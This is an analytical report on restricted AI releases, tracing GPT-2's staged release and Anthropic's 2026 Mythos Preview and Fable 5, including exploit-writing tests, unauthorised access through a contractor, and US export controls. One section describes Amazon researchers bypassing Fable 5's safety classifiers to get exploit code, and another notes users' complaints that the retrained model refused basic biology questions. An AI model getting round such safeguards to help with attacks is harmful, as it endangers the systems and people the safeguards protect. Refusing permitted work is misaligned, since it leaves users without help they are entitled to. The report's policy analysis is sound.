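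Leahy changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. He had also learned that his copy was poor. In his *Addendum*, he compared the two models by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is guessing among, so lower is better. On one standard test, OpenAI's model scored 8.6 and his scored 109. He had at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but he had to guess some of the settings, and he blamed the gap on differences in his training setup. He thought the faults would be easy to fix.

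Gokaslan and Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, had more success. In August, soon after OpenAI's third release, they and their colleagues published a full-sized model, described in *OpenGPT-2*, that matched the original fairly closely on most tests. They estimated the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google again provided. Neither student had built a language model before. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar system whose makers had published the code but at first withheld the largest version.

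By then, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, most of which kept their copies private. On 20 August, OpenAI said that nobody had publicly released a model of that size, but someone did before the end of the month. OpenAI's control had therefore lasted about six months.

On the first day, OpenAI gave rivals much of what they needed by announcing that a familiar type of model would write coherent text if it was large enough and trained on web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Anyone who wanted a copy still had to collect the data, write the code and pay for the training. Not having the unpublished details spoiled Leahy's attempt, but the Brown students succeeded without them. OpenAI also had little idea how soon others would rebuild the model because, according to Solaiman and colleagues, it was largely unable to find out how far other groups had got.

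AVID (2023), a database of AI failures and weaknesses, treats the Brown model as proof that a malicious group with enough skill and computing power could also have rebuilt GPT-2. That is probably right, but a spammer would have needed $50,000 or help from Google. Withholding the weights kept the full model from people who could use it but could not afford to train it, and these are the people most likely to send spam.

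Training a model of GPT-2's standard cost roughly 43,000 dollars in 2019 and about 73 dollars in January 2026, according to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (quoted in Willison, 2026). The cost therefore fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year. At that rate, if the cost starts at *C*, someone with a budget of *B* can afford a copy after ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(2.5) years. With 1,000 dollars, the wait would have been about four years. A well-funded group would not have had to wait at all, so withholding the model let OpenAI control some people's access for much longer than others'.

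A leak can also end a staged release early. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion through its own servers before publishing the weights, but Solaiman reports that the weights leaked after 12 days.

### The charge of hype

Many AI researchers disliked OpenAI's decision. VentureBeat reported that some, including François Chollet, the creator of a widely used programming library, called it a publicity stunt that spread fear. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) described the theory behind this charge, which was that OpenAI knew newspapers would give more space to a dangerous AI than to a merely good one. OpenAI had given some journalists access before the announcement, and one of their outlets told readers in a headline to brace for "the robot apocalypse".

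Nobody outside OpenAI could prove its motives, and it could have been sincerely worried while also enjoying the attention. Its decision about who got access is easier to criticise. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had published only a list of general risks, without a rigorous assessment, and had denied academics the access they needed to assess the risks themselves.

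Other critics worried more about the effect on science. The researcher Anima Anandkumar, in a tweet that Packt Hub reprinted, accused OpenAI of obstructing reproducibility, the ability of other scientists to repeat a result. The Brown students ran into this problem when they could not tell whether they had filtered their data as OpenAI had. They say they tried several times to reach the GPT-2 researchers about the details, without success. EFF feared that other large laboratories would follow OpenAI's example and publish less, in a field where few universities could afford to do the same research.

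A third complaint was that GPT-2 wasn't dangerous enough to justify withholding it. The Next Web reported that Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news and asked whether people should stop having babies. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* predicted that society would become more sceptical of text, as it had of photographs after Photoshop. The Gradient's companion essay, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, replied that fake media had never been so easy to make.

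LeCun was probably right about GPT-2 itself. OpenAI's monitoring found no sign of the flood of fake text it had warned about, even though people could have misused other versions throughout the nine months.

OpenAI answered that the precedent mattered more than this particular model. It expected AI researchers to need publication rules eventually, and wanted to try some out before a mistake could do serious harm. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recalls that people working on AI policy largely welcomed the attempt, even if they didn't think GPT-2 was especially risky. By November other groups had released larger models, but OpenAI completed its staged release anyway to provide a full test case. Leahy accepted a similar argument and described his decision not to publish as mostly symbolic.

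Rehearsing with a fairly harmless model requires little sacrifice and can teach developers useful procedures, such as how to write a sharing agreement. But they can't learn from it whether rivals would hold back a model worth billions of dollars, and a false alarm may make people less willing to believe the next one. Jack Clark, who helped write the announcement, had become more cautious by 2024. Willison (2024) quotes him warning against using "imagined future risks" to justify policy in the present. Developers nevertheless returned to restricted access in 2026, notably with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

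### Whether AI misuse can be patched

Both sides in 2019 borrowed arguments from software security. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw, so OpenAI's delay of many months seemed excessive. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published one, he said they were dangerous and that the danger was a reason for openness, because researchers needed the tools to build defences.

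Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the comparison with software flaws holds. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers could probably have found the flaw anyway, and the vendor can often write a complete patch within weeks, which computers may install automatically.

Other kinds of knowledge help defenders much less. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks by hand in buildings all over the world. At the extreme, the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour build a better shelter.

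Shevlane and Dafoe argue that much of AI is more like the locks than the software, because AI can imitate people and so exploit ordinary social habits. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does.

EFF also pointed out that OpenAI had no vendor to warn about fake news, since the weakness was in society as a whole. It concluded that society had to be told, and that no period of silence would make it safer. Shevlane and Dafoe draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the lack of a vendor, which is that publication does less good. The two positions are easier to reconcile if one distinguishes telling people that a capability exists from giving them the means to use it.

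If an AI can find flaws in web browsers, people can defend against it by patching those flaws. The AI's developer can run it on a browser, send the flaws it finds to the browser's maker, and wait for a fix that will reach most users automatically. Each fix stops attackers from using a particular flaw against people who install it. It therefore makes sense to give browser makers the flaws, and perhaps access to the AI itself, before telling everyone else.

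AI that imitates a chief executive's voice on the phone has no such fix. A detector might help, but Shevlane and Dafoe note that using one could require surveillance of calls and a lot of computing power, and would sometimes flag genuine callers. Telling staff to confirm any payment by calling back on a known number is a good defence, but every firm has to adopt it separately, and so does every family that might get a call from a supposed relative in trouble. Elastic's *Why we release our security research* observes that there will always be "unpatched" people who are new to the internet.

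A public warning is still worthwhile, because people who know that a voice can be faked have a reason to call back and check. They don't need the model's weights for that, whereas criminals would find the weights very useful. The main argument for publishing the weights is that researchers could use them to build detectors. But a developer can publish recordings of the model's output instead, much as OpenAI published samples of GPT-2's writing six months before the full model. Even a public detector can help attackers. When Grover's developers used their detector to filter out the fake articles it could recognise, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

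## Claude Mythos Preview: announced but not released

In April 2026 Anthropic described a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, in detail, called it dangerous and kept it from the public, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. The model could find flaws in software and write programs to exploit them. This danger was easier to defend against than the fake news feared from GPT-2, because the companies that maintain the software could use the model to fix the flaws before attackers had anything similar.

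The news came out early, on 26 March, when Fortune reported that Anthropic had accidentally left unpublished blog posts in a data store that anyone could search. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one draft described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. The draft also set out a plan to let selected organisations use it first, so that they could strengthen their code before a wave of AI-driven attacks. Anthropic confirmed that it had built the model and that a few customers were already testing it.

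The store held nearly 3,000 files. Anthropic blamed human error and said that the files did not involve its AI systems, customer data or security architecture (Nolan, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, 2026). The damage seems to have been small, since the leak came 12 days before the official announcement and gave attackers little more than a name and a general description. It was still an embarrassing mistake for a company about to warn the world about computer security, and it showed that a developer can't count on choosing when the public learns of a model.

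On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use the model for defence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, but the US government suspended access later that month.

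### Why Anthropic went public

Anthropic could have given the model to the same organisations under confidentiality agreements and told nobody else. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, explained in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) why it didn't. He expected other companies to release models with similar abilities within 6 to 18 months and thought the security industry needed to know. Fifty organisations can write fixes, but they can't protect all the world's computers, because everyone else has to install those fixes and would soon have to install them much faster than before.

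Silence would also have done little to slow rivals. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) say in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not train the model specifically to hack. The skill came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working without supervision, which every large AI company is pursuing. A rival could build a similar model without hearing of Mythos Preview, and perhaps without expecting the new model to be dangerous. Axios reported that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model.

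Anthropic withheld the model because it could help people with little skill build cyberattacks. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to look for a serious flaw overnight and had a complete attack by morning. With such a model, very many people would be in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", able to use a result they couldn't have found themselves.

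Carlini and colleagues expect models like this to eventually help defenders more than attackers. They compare them to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard tool of defence. Anthropic intends the head start to get defenders through the dangerous period before models like this favour them. The comparison may make that period sound easier than it will be, because a fuzzer only finds a crash, which a skilled person must then turn into an attack, while Mythos Preview can often do both.

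The announcement also had a drawback, because it alerted attackers that AI had become worth using to search for flaws, and they could try this without Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports a claim by a startup called AISLE that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used as examples. But serious attackers had little to learn from the announcement, since Anthropic had already caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using one of its products in a campaign against about 30 organisations.

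### The charge of marketing

Anthropic found it hard to prove its claims about the model because maintainers had patched fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws the model had found, and describing the others would have helped attackers. For some of these, Anthropic instead published a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. Changing one letter of the document gives a completely different string, and nobody can practically work back from the string to the document. Anthropic promised to publish each document once the disclosure process for that flaw was complete. Anyone can then repeat the calculation, and if the strings match, Anthropic must have had the document when it published the hash in April.

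Publishing a hash is a neat way to disclose that one knows of a flaw without revealing what it is. Until Anthropic publishes the document itself, the hash is no evidence that the flaw is real or serious. Anthropic set itself a limit of 135 days, but the count starts only when it reports the flaw to the people who can fix it, and it had a long queue of flaws to report.

Some people in the industry suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing". Altman may be right, but he is a poor witness. He runs a competitor, and OpenAI released a restricted model of its own, GPT-5.4-Cyber, about a week after Mythos Preview, as Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* points out.

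The charge has some merit. According to the leaked draft, the model was expensive to run and not yet ready for general release, and Graham told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. Anthropic therefore gave up less by withholding the model than newspapers implied when they described it as too dangerous to release. The selected organisations were also potential customers, since Anthropic planned to charge them once their free credits ended.

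Anthropic answered doubts about its claims mainly with the hashes, which Carlini and colleagues present as a way for the company to hold itself accountable. Tests by outsiders answer those doubts better. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of its expert-level tasks, each of which tests a single skill. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

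A real attack involves many such tasks in a row, so AISI also simulates whole computer networks, which it calls ranges. An attack on its range "The Last Ones" takes 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview couldn't finish the other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

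AISI then received a newer version of the model. In May it reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this version had finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to rank models precisely. Two equally good models that each succeeded a little under half the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons.

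The ranges are also easier than many real targets. The attacker starts with access to the network, nobody is defending the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access. AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, including AISI's, into an index. Most of the tests measure how well a model can write working attacks. On this index, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

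The evidence is weaker on how well Mythos Preview finds flaws. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded in public databases. The count was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May, but Anthropic's free credits had also paid for much more searching. The model found only one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl is a heavily audited program for transferring data, and its maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. The lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos Preview was better than those tools.

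Epoch AI concludes that the model's abilities were not just hype. It thinks the clearest advance was in writing attacks. It thinks the gain in searching for flaws was mostly fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. If so, the case for restricting the model is stronger than the charge of marketing suggests, because attackers need working attacks more than defenders, who use them mainly to confirm that a flaw is real.

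### Ten thousand flaws found, far fewer fixed

By 22 May, the partners had together found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6.

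These are the partners' own counts. Anthropic did not say how many of the ten thousand the partners had fixed in total, but it published more detail about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects.

| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Flaws from that list that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
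| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Six independent security firms did most of the checking. If the unchecked flaws were serious as often as the checked ones, there would be nearly 3,900 serious flaws in total. Of the 530 reports, 175 were unchecked because some maintainers asked for the raw findings straight away. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

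Anthropic offered several reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were recent, so maintainers still had much of the usual 90 days to respond, and some had probably fixed flaws without announcing the fixes. Anthropic also admitted that its reports were adding to the load on already overworked maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

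Within 45 days of the announcement, maintainers had patched 75 serious flaws, or about 1.7 a day. At that rate, clearing a backlog of 3,900 would take more than six years. Even at ten times that rate, it would take nearly eight months.

Companies that repair their own code don't have to wait for volunteers. Anthropic reports that customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Mozilla can also send a new version of Firefox straight to most of its users. Anthropic gave 4 million dollars to help volunteer open-source maintainers cope, compared with up to 100 million in credits for running the model. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value, and partners can use them to write patches as well as to find flaws. But most of the programme's budget still went to finding flaws, which the model had already made easy.

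By June Anthropic had accepted much of this criticism. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company will gradually shift its support from finding flaws towards reporting them, fixing them and getting the patches to users.

A patch also prevents more harm if attackers would otherwise have found the flaw. By older estimates of how often people rediscover flaws, many of the 3,900 might have stayed hidden for years, and fixing them would have prevented little harm. Once attackers have a model like Mythos Preview, they will probably find many of the same flaws, so each patch that users install in time removes an opportunity for attack. Most of the benefit of the head start therefore comes later, and nobody can yet count the attacks it prevents.

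### How long the head start lasted

Defenders keep their head start until attackers get a comparable tool, whether from Anthropic, a rival company, a thief or the publisher of an open-weight model. The 63 days between the announcement and the release of Fable 5 measure only how long Anthropic kept models of this class off general sale. Some partners had more time because they had already used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement.

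Whether Fable 5 ended the head start depends on how well its safeguards prevented people from using it for attacks. On 2 June Anthropic said that releasing such a model would require highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later. It may have finished the safeguards that week, or accepted weaker ones than it had described. Either way, a hospital or power company that read the statement on 2 June would reasonably have expected more than a week to prepare.

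OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got close even sooner. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that it had completed about as many steps of "The Last Ones" as Mythos Preview, roughly 22 on average. That comparison used the earlier version of Mythos Preview, and the partners had the stronger one, so they kept some lead. But at the level AISI first measured, the gap between the two closed models was a matter of weeks.

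Open-weight models are the greater worry, because nobody can withdraw them. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the leading ones trailed closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched them with older closed models that had similar scores, and counted the months between the release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on single tasks as Opus 4.6 from February, and on the ranges as Opus 4.5 from the previous November.

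CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, reached a similar result for general ability. It judged GLM-5.2 roughly equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier.

If open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between early August and early November 2026, counting from 7 April. Sixty-three days is about half the shorter estimate and less than a third of the longer one. If Anthropic had wanted only to stay ahead of open-weight models, it could have kept the restriction for at least another two months. That would have given some of the defenders without access longer to install patches, but they would also have waited longer for a tool of their own.

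AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, and open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind it, they would need 11 to 14 months to catch up. That would give defenders until March to June 2027. But Epoch AI found in October that GLM 5.3 could turn Firefox patches into working attacks, which suggests that at least part of the skill had spread within six months. Anthropic forecast on 2 June that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months.

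The tools will probably be cheap when they spread. AISI calculated that one long attempt at a range cost about 85 dollars with Opus 4.6, an estimated 46 dollars with GLM-5.2 and 1.19 dollars with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker can afford many failed attempts at the lowest of these prices, although the cheapest model also made the least progress.

### Outsiders who got in on the first day

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that, despite the restriction, a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through the environment of one of its contractors and had no evidence that the problem had spread to its own core systems.

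The users apparently did no harm. According to Tech Brew, they told Bloomberg that they had built simple websites, and they were reportedly avoiding cybersecurity work. The lack of harm was luck, because people with worse intentions could have used the same access.

The forum already existed to gather information about unreleased models, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, and Fortune had published the name Mythos 12 days before the announcement. The timing still suggests that the announcement prompted the group. But one member claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models, and if that is true, the group didn't need a launch announcement to get into a model.

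Anthropic also widened access on 7 April, when only a smaller group had been using the model. David Lindner, head of information security at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the selected companies could probably use it, and that this made a leak almost inevitable. Anthropic could have shared the model without announcing it, or the reverse. The outsiders got in through a contractor, so sharing the model seems a more important cause than announcing it. The announcement probably affected, at most, when they tried.

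Lindner also said that if members of an online forum could access the model, China already had. He offered no evidence, and using a model through a contractor's account is much less serious than stealing its weights. Anthropic still controlled the computers that ran the model and could cut off anyone it identified.

But Anthropic had to notice the group first. The group used Mythos Preview for two weeks, and Anthropic's statement suggests that the company learned of the problem from journalists. Anthropic's monitoring might have caught a criminal sooner, since people who attack banks are easier to spot than people who build websites. But this is harder to assume because Anthropic apparently didn't find the group itself.

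### The defenders without access

On the day of Bloomberg's report, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did not have the model. CISA helps protect US banks, power plants and other essential services from cyberattacks. The NSA was already using Mythos Preview, and the Commerce Department's CAISI was reportedly testing it.

Anthropic had briefed CISA on what Mythos Preview could do, so the agency was better informed than the Department of Homeland Security had been about Meltdown and Spectre, which the department learned of from the news. Nobody has publicly explained why CISA lacked access to the model. The agency had lost more than a third of its staff, and the Trump administration wanted to cut its budget further. The government was also in a dispute with Anthropic. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos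 despite blacklist* (2026) described the White House discussing federal use of the model while other efforts to exclude the company as a "supply chain risk" continued.

CISA got full access to Mythos Preview in June, about two months after the announcement, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). A US official said the White House still had not set clear rules for how the agency should use it. The programme was meant to provide extra time, but CISA spent most of the 63 days waiting for full access.

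The government also slowed access for other organisations. Around the end of April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives the White House's reasons as security and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint", as quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), and said it was discussing the additions with officials. The unauthorised access had just given the security objection some force, since each new organisation brings more employees and contractors who might give outsiders access.

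On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, after what it described as close work with the US government and others. The organisations had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic said that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware were not well represented in the first group. These industries include the hospitals and power stations that people usually mention when explaining why such a model is dangerous.

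Giving software makers the model first is defensible because choosing partners by how many others depend on their code protects more people than choosing them by how much they have to lose. Most hospitals use operating systems made by others, so when Microsoft or the Linux developers fix a flaw, every hospital that installs the update benefits. Anthropic estimated that for most of its new partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

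The argument is weaker for organisations that write a lot of their own software, or whose equipment comes from a small supplier that was not a participant. JPMorgan Chase could search its systems with Mythos Preview in April, while most other banks could not. Security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks gained experience with a tool that smaller competitors could not use. Tech Brew noted that Anthropic had not published a full list of participants, so a company couldn't easily check whether its suppliers were searching their code.

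People without access to Mythos Preview could still do much of the work with publicly available models, if Epoch AI is right that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. Anthropic also gave trusted security teams its partners' tools on request. The public announcement helped most, because it gave people without access a reason to ask their managers for funding.

Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools available. The roughly 200 organisations with access in June were at most 0.1 per cent of that number. On 6 October Anthropic opened an expanded programme with three levels of access and moved the existing Glasswing members into one of them. Security teams can apply to the programme, which should make it much easier for a bank or software company with its own security staff to get access. A small hospital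 with nobody to fill in the application will still depend on its suppliers to find the flaws and on someone to install the patches.

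## Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek-R1: government action after release

The US government stopped Anthropic from selling Claude Fable 5 three days after its release on 9 June 2026. Anthropic had released it together with Claude Mythos 5, which it gave only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks and Mythos 5 has fewer.

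At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, barring it from giving either model to foreign nationals without a licence. By midnight the company had switched off both models for all customers worldwide. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls this the first time government intervention led to the suspension of general access to a model. Italy's privacy regulator had pushed OpenAI into suspending ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, but only in Italy.

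### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Until June, the United States had used export controls in AI almost entirely to keep advanced chips from China. The rules also apply inside the country. If a company shares controlled technology with a foreign national in its California office, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. This doesn't apply to American citizens or permanent residents.

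Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying the models "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the rule also covered, for example, a French engineer working in Boston on a temporary visa. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged on, and it knew even less about the people it served through other companies. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client advisory from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that businesses build such models into their own software, which may send requests automatically on behalf of a foreign employee or contractor. The order took effect immediately and threatened criminal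 penalties, so the safe course was to suspend access for everyone.

The order even covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that barring foreign employees from a model could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix it.

It is doubtful whether Anthropic was exporting anything. A Fable 5 user in Berlin sends questions over the internet and gets answers, but never gets the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires the "release" of a technology. The bureau that runs the controls said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

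The possibility of distillation shouldn't make every answer from a model an export. Distillation means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, and Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. The government could argue that the answers are exports because users can extract the model's abilities from them. But the deemed export rule exempts the machine-readable form of ordinary programs, even though a patient expert can work back from it to the source code, and the same reasoning should apply to a model's answers.

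Rozenshtein finds the order's legal basis at least plausible, because some of a model's answers, such as information needed to develop tools for cyberattacks, might themselves count as controlled technology. He also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Its supporters presumably thought that existing law didn't do so.

### The reported bypass

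The government acted after researchers at Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found prompts that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no details of these findings. According to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), he mentioned the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models.

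The two sides described Amazon's finding very differently. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the bypass could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed the company's "recklessness". Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, that it had seen the method find a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass.

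Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports further tests in which less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model it sells.

How much this proves depends on how the safeguards work. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor each conversation and stop Fable 5 from answering when a request looks dangerous. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic left a margin for error by setting them to also block many requests that are probably harmless. Someone who gets past the classifiers may only get answers to those requests, whereas a "universal" bypass would allow a whole class of dangerous work. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others tested the safeguards for thousands of hours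 before the launch and found no universal bypass.

If Amazon's method reached only the margin, it added almost nothing to what attackers could already do, and the suspension prevented almost no harm. But Anthropic's retest covered the results in Amazon's report, and the same method might also have worked for something harder. Anthropic says the method exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos models apart, and that researchers at the Commerce Department's own CAISI agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

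Officials say they did their own analysis. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). When the committee asked whether his bureau had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. If CAISI did supply it, the centre helped to justify the shutdown and then praised the safeguards. Outsiders can't reconcile these positions without seeing the evaluation. Anthropic has the stronger case on the public evidence, though much of that evidence comes from the company itself.

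A software company that learns of a flaw normally keeps its product on sale while it writes a patch. Anthropic had an advantage over most software companies because a fix on its own servers protects every user at once, without anyone installing an update. It had improved its safeguards within 18 days of the order. These facts are a good argument for a short private repair period with the model still running, unless the bypass was as dangerous as Sacks claimed or Anthropic really had refused to repair it.

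### What Anthropic agreed to

The government relented in two stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available to the public again the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time. When it blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic admitted that the classifier would also interrupt harmless programming work more often. After Fable 5 returned, some users complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted their coding more than before.

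The other conditions mostly concerned disclosure to the government. In a letter described in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks itself, report malicious activity, and work with officials on standards and releases for these two models and future ones. Anthropic separately promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious bypasses, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

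A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Telling officials in advance therefore did not protect the model from an order three days after launch.

The industry had no agreed way to rate the severity of a bypass, which probably made the dispute worse. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could learn of it. Based on Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first measure. An official who thought the same method might unlock harder attacks would score it higher, so a shared scale won't settle a disagreement about the facts.

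### Who objected

On 14 June a group of security professionals led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, sent Lutnick and the national cyber director an open letter asking them to lift the order. It had more than 80 signatures that day and nearly 150 by 16 June. The signatories included people from Nvidia and Adobe and, according to Defense One (2026), academics, some of them from Johns Hopkins University. According to SC Media, the signatories argued that the bypass had only let people check code for security problems, which is defensive work. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research" (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

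Some of this support must have been awkward for Anthropic. SecurityWeek quoted the signatories as calling its Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Anthropic says that Mythos 5 does this work better than any other model. If the signatories were right, the order was pointless, and much of the original case for restricting Mythos was weak too.

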